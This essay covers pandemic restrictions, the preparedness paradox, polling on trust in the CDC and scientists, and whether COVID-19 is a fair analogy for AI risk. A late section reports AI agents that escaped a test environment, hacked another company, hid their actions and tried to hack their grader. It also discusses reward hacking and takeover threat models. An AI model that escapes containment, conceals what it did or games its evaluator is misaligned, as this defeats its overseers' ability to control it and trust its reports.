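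Infection levels do not explain these differences well. The OECD's *The State of Global Education* (2021) reports that between January 2020 and May 2021, upper secondary schools in seven countries, including Poland and Mexico, had more than 200 days of disruption, while those in Norway, New Zealand and Spain had fewer than 50. New Zealand had kept the virus out, but Spain and France barely closed their upper secondary schools in early 2021 despite high case numbers.

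Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning*, pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations. *More than one third of year's learning lost in pandemic*, from Oxford's Department of Social Policy and Intervention, puts this at about 35% of a normal school year. A normal year's learning is therefore about 0.4 standard deviations. Di Pietro (2023), in *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement*, found a larger deficit of about 0.19, or nearly half a year, with the biggest losses in maths and science. Two other reviews, summarized in *The Impact of School Closures on Learning and Mental Health of Children*, found deficits of 0.10 and 0.11, or about a quarter of a year.

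These figures measure what pupils lost during the pandemic, and closed schools were not the only cause. Children also lived through illness, bereavement and their parents' unemployment. International test results from 2025 are a further reason for caution about blaming closures. Chalkbeat's *U.S. students score above average in reading* (2026) reports that American 15-year-olds had some of their lowest scores ever in maths and reading, but that other countries were doing worse. If closures were the main influence on scores years later, the United States should have slipped against other countries. Within the United States, younger pupils have regained ground while older ones have not, according to ABC News' *Teens' reading and math scores have stagnated, US test results show* (2026).

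The number of lives the closures saved is harder to estimate, because governments usually closed schools in the same weeks as they imposed other restrictions. *Early school closures can reduce the first-wave of the COVID-19 pandemic development* (Klimek-Tulwin and Tulwin, 2020) compared countries by how far the epidemic had advanced when they closed schools, but governments that closed schools early probably imposed other restrictions early too. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of School Closure in COVID-19–Related Syndromes* cites a review that put the share of deaths prevented by school closure alone at 2% to 4%, less than for other kinds of distancing.

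### Rules with little behind them

School closures at least had a plausible purpose. Some places even forbade people to take long walks alone, one of the restrictions Macedo and Lee (2025) object to in *In Covid's wake*. This made little sense even in March 2020, because the virus spreads from person to person and someone walking alone across a field has nobody to infect. The best defence is that police can enforce "stay at home" more easily than a rule with exceptions, but officials who relied on this policing argument should have said so.

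England made a similar choice that September. It limited gatherings to six people and counted children towards the six, although SAGE and some ministers had pushed for an exemption. The government refused because it wanted "clarity and simplicity". Scotland exempted children under 12 from its limit. A family of two parents and four children in England could not meet a grandparent, while the same family in Scotland could if at least one child was under 12. Simple rules are easier to remember, but people also notice when a rule makes no sense in their case.

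### Macedo and Lee, and the British inquiry

The best-known academic criticism of the restrictions is *In Covid's Wake*, by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee (2025). They argue that the institutions that should have debated the response suppressed debate instead. In their account, politicians handed decisions to scientists and health officials, who imposed restrictions far beyond what pre-pandemic thinking supported, and dissenters such as the scientists behind the Great Barrington Declaration were marginalized. Tocqueville 21's *ABC Interview* (2025) describes the book as addressed to American liberals, which makes it harder to dismiss as a partisan attack.

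According to Penn LDI, Macedo and Lee direct much of their criticism at a "laptop elite" of professionals who designed the restrictions and could work comfortably from home. This criticism has considerable merit. Michael Gove, a British cabinet minister at the time, told the inquiry that the government had paid too little attention to the effect on children, especially vulnerable ones. But poor and disadvantaged people were also the most likely to die of the virus, as Hallett points out, so lifting restrictions would have put them at risk as well.

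The book is weaker on whether restrictions worked. In an article by Princeton SPIA (2025), Lee recalls doubting from the start that the virus could be contained. Comparing places with more and fewer restrictions cannot easily settle whether the restrictions worked, because governments tended to impose the harshest measures where the virus was already doing the most damage. An effective measure can then look useless, just as a medicine can look useless because the people who take it are sicker on average than those who don't. A journal's *Book Review* of *In Covid's Wake* opens by noting that there is still no clear consensus on the overall impact of the measures.

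In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the first lockdown, but criticised them for waiting too long. Citing modelling, it estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of the total. It added that if governments had brought in the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner, they might not have needed a lockdown.

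The 23,000 is a model's estimate, and it depends on how people would have behaved in a week when far fewer of them knew someone who was ill. It still helps to put school closures in proportion. If 23,000 deaths are 48% of the total, about 48,000 people died in England's first wave, and 2% to 4% of that is roughly 1,000 to 2,000. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different models, but the timing of the whole package seems to have mattered at least ten times as much as the decision on schools.

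Macedo and Lee and the inquiry agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Hallett wants governments to avoid lockdowns. She found that ministers had not scrutinized what closing schools would do to children, and that none of the four governments entered the first lockdown with a plan for leaving it. A reader could accept both that Britain should have acted earlier in March and that it should have kept schools open longer.

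### The laws that followed

The backlash changed state laws in the United States. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021) cites a Kaiser Health News finding that at least 26 states had permanently weakened their governments' powers to protect public health by September 2021. It attributes this to Republican legislators and to voters angry about lockdowns and mask mandates. According to Becker's Hospital Review, at least 16 states had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation.

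A more systematic count, the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023), found 1,531 bills on health powers from January 2021 to 20 May 2022, of which 191 became law. Sixty-five of those laws reduced emergency authority, while 17 expanded it.

State laws limiting public health powers differ a good deal, though public health lawyers tend to treat them all as a danger. Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022), for example, is subtitled "Hazardous for Our Health". Some of the laws that the Center for Public Health Law Research lists cap how long an emergency order can last, or let the legislature end it. Under such a law, a governor facing a new epidemic can still act on the first day but has to justify the measure again later. A law that forbids a type of order is more dangerous, because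 it will also apply to a disease that kills children, as pandemic flu can. In some cases, legislators angry about how officials used quarantine against COVID-19 have made it harder to use against a worse disease.

### Right at the time, needless afterwards

People arguing about restrictions often use two different standards without noticing. They may judge a decision ex ante, by whether it was sensible given what was known at the time, or ex post, by how it turned out.

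Suppose a $10 precaution would prevent a $100 loss that has a 20% chance of happening. The precaution is worth taking because the expected loss without it is $20. But there is an 80% chance that the loss would not have happened anyway, and then the precaution will look like a waste of $10. Someone who takes five such precautions against unrelated dangers spends $50 and avoids $100 in losses on average, yet has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of needing none of them. The officials who in 2009 bought swine flu vaccine that nobody used were in this position.

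The same arithmetic also limits which precautions officials can justify. If the precaution would prevent only 40% of the loss, its expected benefit falls to 8, which is less than its cost. A continuing precaution needs a new calculation each time it is renewed. Suppose it costs 10 a month, and after four months better evidence lowers the estimated chance of the loss in the next month from 20% to 5%. The expected benefit of another month is then only 5, so the precaution should end.

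School closures fit this pattern fairly well. In March 2020 officials did not know whether children drove the epidemic, and hospitals were weeks from being full. By the summer they knew more about the risks and had seen the harm closures did. A parent can therefore think, without relying on hindsight, that closing schools in March was reasonable but keeping them closed in later months was not.

### The preparedness paradox

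The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. If a flood wall keeps a town dry, residents see an expensive wall but not the damage it prevented.

In the example above, the precaution always works, so nothing bad happens whether or not the danger was real. Seeing that nothing happened should therefore leave a listener's estimate unchanged at 20%. Critics of the precaution are mistaken when they treat the outcome as evidence that it was unnecessary.

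But a good outcome is no evidence that the precaution worked, either, and people can misuse the paradox to claim that it did. Someone who bans solitary walks can say that deaths would have been higher without the ban, just as someone who sprinkles salt on the doorstep to keep out tigers can point to the absence of tigers. People can defend any precaution equally well this way, so the defence doesn't show that a particular one was worth having.

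One way to show that a precaution worked is to look at places or times in which people did without it. In autumn 2020 Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for one week before bringing them back, and Hallett notes that this coincided with a 25% rise in cases. One week in one small place is weak evidence, since cases might have risen anyway, but it is better than pointing to deaths that did not happen. The comparison is harder to interpret for the millennium bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before 1 January 2000, and little went wrong, even in countries that had spent much less. Sceptics took this as proof of waste, while defenders replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

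Officials can also make a precaution easier to test by saying in advance what they expect to see if it is working, and what would convince them that it isn't.

### What makes a restriction easier to accept

British advisers had some idea of how to prevent a backlash before it happened. In March 2020 SAGE's behavioural scientists wrote that whether people saw a measure as legitimate would depend partly on how clearly its purpose was explained. In July SAGE added that people were more likely to keep supporting measures if officials could explain logically why they were imposing some and lifting others. This advice rests mostly on professional judgment and the experience of the pandemic, not on experiments on restrictions.

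In 2021, Germany published its conditions for restricting in-person teaching. Once a region had more than 100 cases per 100,000 people, its schools had to teach partly at home, and after three days above 165 they had to move all lessons online. Parents could look up the local figure and anticipate these changes. But under such a threshold, a school with no cases can close because of an outbreak in a nearby factory. The OECD wanted published criteria, with some freedom for local schools in applying them.

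End dates help only if officials are honest about them. In March 2020 the White House asked Americans for "15 Days to Slow the Spread", then extended the guidelines by a month before the 15 days were over. Some people have quoted the slogan as a broken promise ever since. It would have been safer for officials to set a review date, saying that they would decide again in 15 days and which figures they would look at. Hallett credits the UK's four governments with planning the exit from the 2021 lockdown more effectively than before, though she adds that vaccines made it much easier.

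Admitting a policy's downsides is probably the hardest of these, because opponents can quote the admission. Whitty did it on the radio on 4 March 2020, when he said that closing schools would cause significant disruption and should come as late as possible. He could later argue for reopening schools without having to explain a change of position.

### Two AI precautions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and others had built a similar model.

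The US government's order of 12 June 2026 was more forceful. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week. It took both models offline and said it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter, according to Newsday (2026). The department later let selected partners use the models, then lifted the controls. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported on 1 July that global access was back.

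| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The developer | The US government |
| Reason given | Fake news, spam, impersonation | National security |
| Review date | Six months | None made public |
| Conditions for lifting | Only general ones | None made public |
| Time until full access | Almost nine months | 19 days |

People sometimes cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and in hindsight it was one. The preparedness paradox does not explain the lack of harm, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and the feared flood of fake text still did not follow. That is fairly good evidence that this model was not very dangerous. The decision to delay was easier to defend at the time. Researchers lost some months of access to one model, and even a small chance of serious misuse could justify that. OpenAI had also given its reasons and a date, so outsiders could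 check them against what happened.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the 2026 order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, because they don't know how likely the harm was or how much of it the order would prevent. The fact that nothing terrible happened during the 19 days doesn't settle the question. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report concerns that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government had not published the order, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw it.

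The government may have had a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help someone misuse it. It could still have published the kind of test the models had to pass and a date for reviewing the order. Neither would have helped an attacker, and other developers would have learned what the government expected of them.

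## How far trust in experts fell, and why

It is fair to say that trust in the CDC collapsed among Republicans between 2019 and 2021 and among Democrats after 2024. But Americans' trust in scientists in general and in their own doctors did not collapse, despite the common claim that trust in experts did during the pandemic.

### Scientists and doctors

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report that 86% had at least a fair amount of confidence in January 2019 and 87% in April 2020. The figure fell to 73% in October 2023 and had risen to 77% two years later.

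The General Social Survey, which has run since 1972, includes a similar question about the scientific community. *Confidence in science fell in 2022 while political divides persisted, poll shows* (Burakoff, 2023) reports that 48% of adults had "a great deal of confidence" in both 2018 and 2021. That share fell to 39% in 2022, when another 48% had "only some."

April 2020 is a misleading starting point for measuring the decline because trust was unusually high then. The share of people with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists was 24% in 2016, 35% in 2019, 43% in April 2020 and 29% in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 2025 share is about a third lower than in April 2020 but still higher than in 2016. However, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 84% in 2016 to 79% in 2025, so trust has not simply returned to normal.

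Germany had a similar spike in trust. In the Science Barometer, a regular survey by the non-profit Wissenschaft im Dialog, 54% of Germans said they trusted science and research in 2018 and 46% in 2019. That rose to 73% in April 2020, then fell to 60% by November and 55% in 2024. Trust therefore seems to have risen sharply and then returned to roughly its 2018 level.

The most dramatic American figure comes from *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 443,455 people over nearly four years. The share with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. The survey asked about trust to handle the COVID-19 outbreak until August 2022, and about trust "to do what is right" after that. It recruited people through commercial online panels, not at random, but weighted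 their answers to match the population.

Most people who stopped reporting "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals seem to have moved down only one step, to "some." The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that the share with "a lot" of trust fell by 22 points before 2023, while the share with at least "some" fell by only 6. In the spring and summer of 2023, 42% of respondents trusted doctors and hospitals a lot, 47% trusted them some, and fewer than 3% did not trust them at all.

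Americans' trust in their own doctors has been steadier. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87% were confident in August 2026 that their healthcare provider gave them trustworthy public health information, compared with 88% in September 2024.

### Five ratings of one agency

Pollsters put approval of the CDC in 2026 anywhere from 26% to 61%, depending on the question. The lowest figure is from Gallup's *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). The others are from *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026), Annenberg, KFF (2026), and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026).

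| Pollster | Month in 2026 | Answer counted as positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | September | CDC is doing an excellent or good job | 26% |
| Pew | September–October | Favourable opinion of CDC | 47% |
| KFF | January | At least a fair amount of trust in its vaccine information | 47% |
| Harvard | March–April | At least some trust in its health recommendations | 50% |
| Annenberg | August | At least somewhat confident that its information is trustworthy | 61% |

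A figure for trust in CDC is hard to interpret without knowing what the poll asked. Someone who thinks CDC does a mediocre job but somewhat trusts its advice counts against the agency in Gallup's poll and for it in Harvard's. The trend is clearer, because Gallup, KFF, Harvard and Annenberg have all recorded a fall since 2024 or 2025. According to the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In*, a summary of the Harvard poll, the share of people who trusted CDC's recommendations "a great deal" fell from 38% to 12% in a year.

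### Two falls, among different people

Gallup's ratings of the CDC fell to 50% in 2014, the year of the Ebola scare, but recovered to 66% by 2017. They have since fallen twice without recovering, from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021, and from 40% in 2024 to 26% in 2026. Republicans account for most of the fall after 2019, and Democrats for most of the fall after 2024. The earlier KFF figures are from KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025).

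| Pollster | Republicans, first fall | Republicans, latest | Democrats, second fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 70% (2019) to 16% (2021) | 32% (2026) | 65% (2024) to 20% (2026) |
| KFF | 90% (March 2020) to 40% (September 2023) | 43% (January 2026) | 88% (September 2023) to 55% (January 2026) |
| Harvard | No figure | 67% (spring 2026) | 92% (2025) to 34% (2026) |

These pollsters interview different people each time, so some of the change could come from people switching parties. Hatton, Barry and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *American Trust in Science & Institutions in the Time of COVID-19* by following the same people from April 2020 to the summer of 2021 and recording their party at the start. Republicans' trust in the CDC as a source on the pandemic fell from 75% to 43%, and their trust in medical experts fell from 82% to 60%. Their trust in science in general fell by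 only 11 points. Democrats' trust in science stayed between 85% and 89%.

Trust fell a second time after the agency's leadership and what it told people changed. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025. That November, CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, and by January 2026 it had cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. In a KFF poll, 53% of people who had heard about the new schedule said it made them trust federal health agencies less, while 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Among Democrats in this group, 80% said less.

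Pollsters disagree about how far Democrats' trust in CDC has fallen. In January 2026, KFF found that Democrats still trusted CDC more than Republicans did, but a few months later Harvard found them only half as trusting as Republicans. Harvard counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it. It also asked about health recommendations in general, while KFF asked only about vaccines, a subject on which many Republicans still distrust CDC whoever runs it.

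Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treated the fall in trust in doctors and the fall in trust in federal agencies as the same. When a reporter asked him in December 2025 about declining trust in his agency, he cited figures from Perlis and colleagues on trust in doctors and hospitals. Those figures came mostly from the pandemic. Annenberg found that trust in doctors was fairly flat from 2023 onwards, while trust in the federal agencies fell in 2025.

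Other health bodies lost less trust. In the Harvard poll, trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and trust in local ones fell from 82% to 70%. Research!America's *How much confidence do you have in each of the following* asks about "public health officials" without naming an agency. About 73% had at least a fair amount of confidence in them in 2020, 65% in 2025 and 71% in 2026. Confidence rose between 2025 and 2026 while ratings of CDC fell, which suggests that many people judge the profession separately from the agency.

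### Weighing the causes

Changes in advice do not seem to have been the main cause, since they should have lowered trust soon afterward and among everyone who heard about them. The CDC reversed its mask advice in April 2020, but Pew found that 39% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in scientists that November, the same share as in April. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 85% to 77% over those months, but the larger drop, to 63%, came in the following year. Among Democrats, who heard the same reversals, the share stayed close to 90%.

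The timing fits party cues better, though it can't establish the cause by itself. Hatton and colleagues found that Republicans' trust in the CDC and other health authorities fell especially between the November 2020 election and July 2021, the period in which Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump. Anthony Fauci's admission about his herd immunity figures and the arrival of the vaccines came in the same months.

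Trust in CDC also doesn't depend only on which party holds the White House. In 2019, with Trump as president, 64% of Americans rated CDC's work as excellent or good, including 70% of Republicans. If Republicans made up about 45% of the sample, everyone else must have averaged about 59%. Many Democrats therefore approved of CDC under a Republican president, so Trump's return alone doesn't explain why they changed their minds. Among Republicans, the figure has recovered only to 32%, less than half its 2019 level, even though a president of their own party now chooses the agency's leaders. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* reports one pollster's view that the next Democratic presidency will be a test, because it will show whether Republican support drops again.

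Suspicion of officials' motives is common in both parties. In KFF's July 2025 poll, 57% of adults had little or no confidence that agencies like CDC based their decisions on science rather than personal views, and 63% doubted that the agencies could act without outside interference. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans agreed on both points. People who already distrust an agency tend to call it dishonest, so these answers may be a result of distrust as well as a cause. Many Americans still trust Fauci, the official most often accused of a noble lie. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of Americans were confident that he had given trustworthy information, compared with 38% for Kennedy.

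The evidence that hardship lowered trust is weaker. Perlis and colleagues found in 2023 that women, people aged 25 to 64, poorer people, Black people and rural people trusted doctors and hospitals less, and adjusting for party barely changed this. Working-age adults had more to lose from closed schools and workplaces than pensioners did. But some of these groups may have trusted doctors less before 2020 as well. Black Americans suffered badly from both the virus and unemployment, yet Kennedy and Kikuchi report that their confidence in scientists was about the same as five years earlier, whereas White Republicans' confidence fell from 85% to 64%.

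A long decline in Republicans' confidence in science explains why they were readier than Democrats to lose trust in 2020, but it can't explain why their rating of CDC fell by 54 points in two years. Hatton and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which 72% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats had high confidence in science in 1975. By 2021 the figures were 45% and 79%. Druckman, Schulman and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, also describe fairly stable trust overall and a widening gap between the parties. *The widening political divide over science*, which follows the General Social Survey to 2024, also finds falling confidence among people who regularly attend religious services. *The surprising truth about trust in science* links the drop in trust in 2022 to a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. If so, some of that drop had little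 to do with what health officials said.

The evidence therefore best supports party cues as the main cause of the first fall in trust, and the agency's new leadership and message as the main cause of the second. Changed advice and suspected dishonesty probably also contributed, by giving hostile politicians something to criticize.

### How to tell the causes apart

A better test would need to start before the next emergency. Researchers could question the same people every month and ask separately about officials' competence, honesty and good will. A change of advice should mainly lower people's ratings of competence, while ratings of honesty should fall most when people discover a deception. Researchers could measure the effect of hardship by comparing families on either side of a state border who lived under different school rules.

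Researchers would also need an experiment, because politicians tend to attack officials just when the advice changes, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Participants could read about an official who either kept or changed the advice, did or did not admit to having shaded the truth, and was or was not attacked by the leaders of the participant's party. With 500 people reading each of the eight versions, the study would need 4,000 participants. If trust fell only when the advice changed and party leaders also attacked, neither cause alone would explain the fall.

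### Does trust make people comply?

Officials care about trust partly because they expect people who trust them to follow their advice. The correlation is strong. Hatton and colleagues found that, other things equal, support for masks was 34 points higher among people with a lot of trust in science than among people with none. Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of having had a COVID-19 vaccine were 7.6 times as high among people who trusted doctors and hospitals a lot as among those who did not trust them at all. But the ratio fell to 4.9 when they adjusted for age, income and similar differences, and to 1.9 when they also adjusted for trust in scientists and in other people generally. Much of the link may therefore come from other differences between people who trust doctors and people who don't.

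Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested this by changing people's trust. They showed unvaccinated Germans ten real statements by well-known scientists about COVID-19, including its symptoms and future waves, and told them after each one whether it had proved correct. One group saw eight correct statements out of ten, and the other saw two. None of the statements concerned masks, vaccines or other precautions.

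Seeing the scientists' mistakes lowered trust. In the first of three experiments, with 1,707 people in May 2021, average trust was 4.3 out of 7 in the group that saw mostly errors and 5.0 in the other group. But the group that saw mostly errors was no less willing to keep their distance or wash their hands, and was slightly more willing to wear masks and be vaccinated. Wingen and colleagues suspected that the errors had frightened people into taking care. In a second experiment, they measured fear and found no difference between the groups, and the greater willingness to wear masks and be vaccinated did not reappear. A third experiment, about an imaginary future pandemic, also found no effect on intentions, as did an analysis of all 3,761 people in the two groups across the experiments.

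In the second experiment, trust and willingness to be vaccinated had a correlation of 0.61 among people who saw no statements. The statements moved trust by 0.47 standard deviations. If the correlation were entirely causal, willingness should have moved by about 0.29 standard deviations (0.47 × 0.61). It moved by 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way.

This is good evidence that a brief change in trust does not quickly change what people intend to do. It is much weaker evidence about trust that builds up or wears away over years, as Wingen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only one country and measured intentions, not behaviour. Their participants also learned that scientists had been wrong, not that they had lied, although in a pilot the statements lowered ratings of scientists' integrity as well as their expertise.

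The result weakens a common argument against strategic messaging, that people will be less likely to follow later advice from officials caught distorting the truth. That may still happen, but the fact that trusting people comply more doesn't show that it will. Petersen and colleagues had already shown that trust and vaccine acceptance can move in opposite directions, although both fell among people who read the CDC's new text on autism.

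### Whom people trust on AI

Surveys about AI mostly ask whether people trust organizations to build or regulate it, and seldom whether people believe what those organizations say about its dangers. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier.

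Americans trust AI researchers more than technology companies, but less than other scientists. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers came first, with 50% expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them, just ahead of the military and further ahead of technology companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips*, based on 2024 data, reports that people saw AI scientists as less competent, less trustworthy, and less likely to share their values than scientists in general.

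People who distrust a company's conduct may still believe its warnings. Someone who thinks an AI company is reckless may believe its chief executive when he says the product is dangerous, or may suspect him of advertising its power. Engagious's focus groups suggest that the reaction may depend on the listener's politics. Researchers could measure this by showing people the same warning, randomly attributed to a company head, a university researcher or a government testing institute, and asking whether they believe it.

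Politicians would choose the leaders of a government institute, as they do at CDC, which lost the trust of most Republicans under one president and of most Democrats under the next. So although an institute seems like the natural alternative to companies with a product to sell, it could lose trust in the same way.

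## Whether the pandemic comparison fits AI

Researchers who worry about AI began drawing lessons from the pandemic within months of its start. They mainly wanted to know whether governments would act on a danger they could see growing. In February 2026 an AI entrepreneur made a simpler version of the comparison, which reached tens of millions of readers, and that September the heads of the leading AI companies also issued warnings. By then there was enough evidence to check some of what people had said in 2020.

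### Krakovna's argument

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the pandemic with a slow AI takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, AI grows powerful over years and has visible effects along the way. Krakovna used a definition from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be much faster than current growth. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% and takes more than 20 years to double.

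Krakovna concluded, tentatively, that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved. Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because governments could learn from trouble with weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these chances and that most institutions had wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but had not prepared for a similar virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China. As late as March 2020, people were calling the danger "overblown", and anyone who wanted to act sooner seemed to be panicking.

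After the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, Krakovna added more examples. Britain had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, and Canada and Britain had banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading in both countries. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice.

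South Korea and Taiwan also improved through experience, since both had recently suffered a serious outbreak. If governments learn only from experience that is recent, painful and local, most will learn little from an AI accident at a company in another country.

### Shah's replies, and the answers to him

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, doubted that the pandemic was a good guide to AI. He estimated that most institutions had taken about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for AI if the important decisions could take years. He admitted that AI might never produce a crisis obvious enough to make governments hurry.

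Shah also thought AI's underlying problems would be less novel by the time they became dangerous. The pandemic had caused difficulties with no recent precedent, such as a mask shortage in every country at once. With AI, he expected researchers to have seen the causes of misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) in weaker systems first. One reader found this surprising, because nobody has built an AI system more capable than people. Others pointed out that governments had failed at problems they already understood, and Krakovna replied that anyone could have foreseen a mask shortage in a global pandemic. American officials had foreseen it in their 2019 exercise. Shah conceded that this weakened his point and edited his comment to say so.

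Shah's last point was that people can prevent a dangerous AI system from existing but can mostly only limit the harm from a virus. The fair comparison would then be with what governments did before 2020 to stop pandemics from starting. Krakovna answered that governments could have done more on prevention too, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that such measures lower the chance of a pandemic but said they cannot eliminate it.

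Another commenter thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning, while everyone would notice AI changing the economy. Krakovna replied that the scramble of early 2020 did resemble a faster takeoff, one lasting months, but that the poor preparation before 2020 was a better match for a slow takeoff. This is the most convincing version of her comparison. It also weakens Shah's point about time, because British officials had more than three years to act on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus and had not fully implemented most of them.

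She also doubted that visible AI would settle the argument. She wrote that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would take the danger more seriously, and others would say that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

### What 2026 adds to the exchange

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. ABC7's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes a swarm of about 700 agents that tried to hide what they had done. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adds that they tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

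Researchers had known about this kind of failure for a decade. In 2016 OpenAI described an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but circled endlessly to collect bonus points. In both the boat race and the later incident, the systems seem to have pursued a score instead of the purpose behind it. The incident supports Shah's claim that the underlying problem would be familiar. It also supports Krakovna, because researchers still had no reliable fix after ten years. OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, so the incident is weaker evidence about products that still have them.

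Shah was right that there would be years, since more than six passed between his comment and that autumn. People disagree about how many are left. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He also thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. If he is right, much of the extra time in a slow takeoff comes before safety researchers can make full use of it. Governments could still have used those years to write laws and train inspectors.

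In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees with Shah about prevention. He argues that the risk from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But his plan requires other companies, and eventually China, to cooperate. One careless developer could undo the work of several careful ones, much as one country's outbreak could spread to countries that had contained the virus.

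The official response to the incident and the warnings was fast but weak. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation and reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Most governments took about six weeks to act on WHO's alarm in January 2020, but they then used the law.

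Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, predicted in a reply to Krakovna that AI risk would become politicized. He thought a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies to obstruct a response. He was more pessimistic than Krakovna because better institutions would then require deep political reform, which many people were already attempting without much success. His prediction has come only partly true so far. American voters have not divided by party over AI safety, but some of the people involved have become partisan figures, and Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". Amodei still signed Trump's accord, but he called it only "a start".

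A later forum post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, drew a milder lesson from the whole pandemic. It advised readers to expect the median outcome, with partial solutions and much misinformation, rather than complete success or disaster. One reader objected that this is no comfort if the median outcome is extinction. The objection is sound, since governments could recover from their COVID-19 mistakes partly because the virus killed only a small share of the people it infected. People who fear losing control of AI think there may be no such chance to recover, and we can't tell from the pandemic whether they are right.

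### Shumer's "February 2020"

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. He believed AI was at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". The essay had 65 million views two days after he posted it, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

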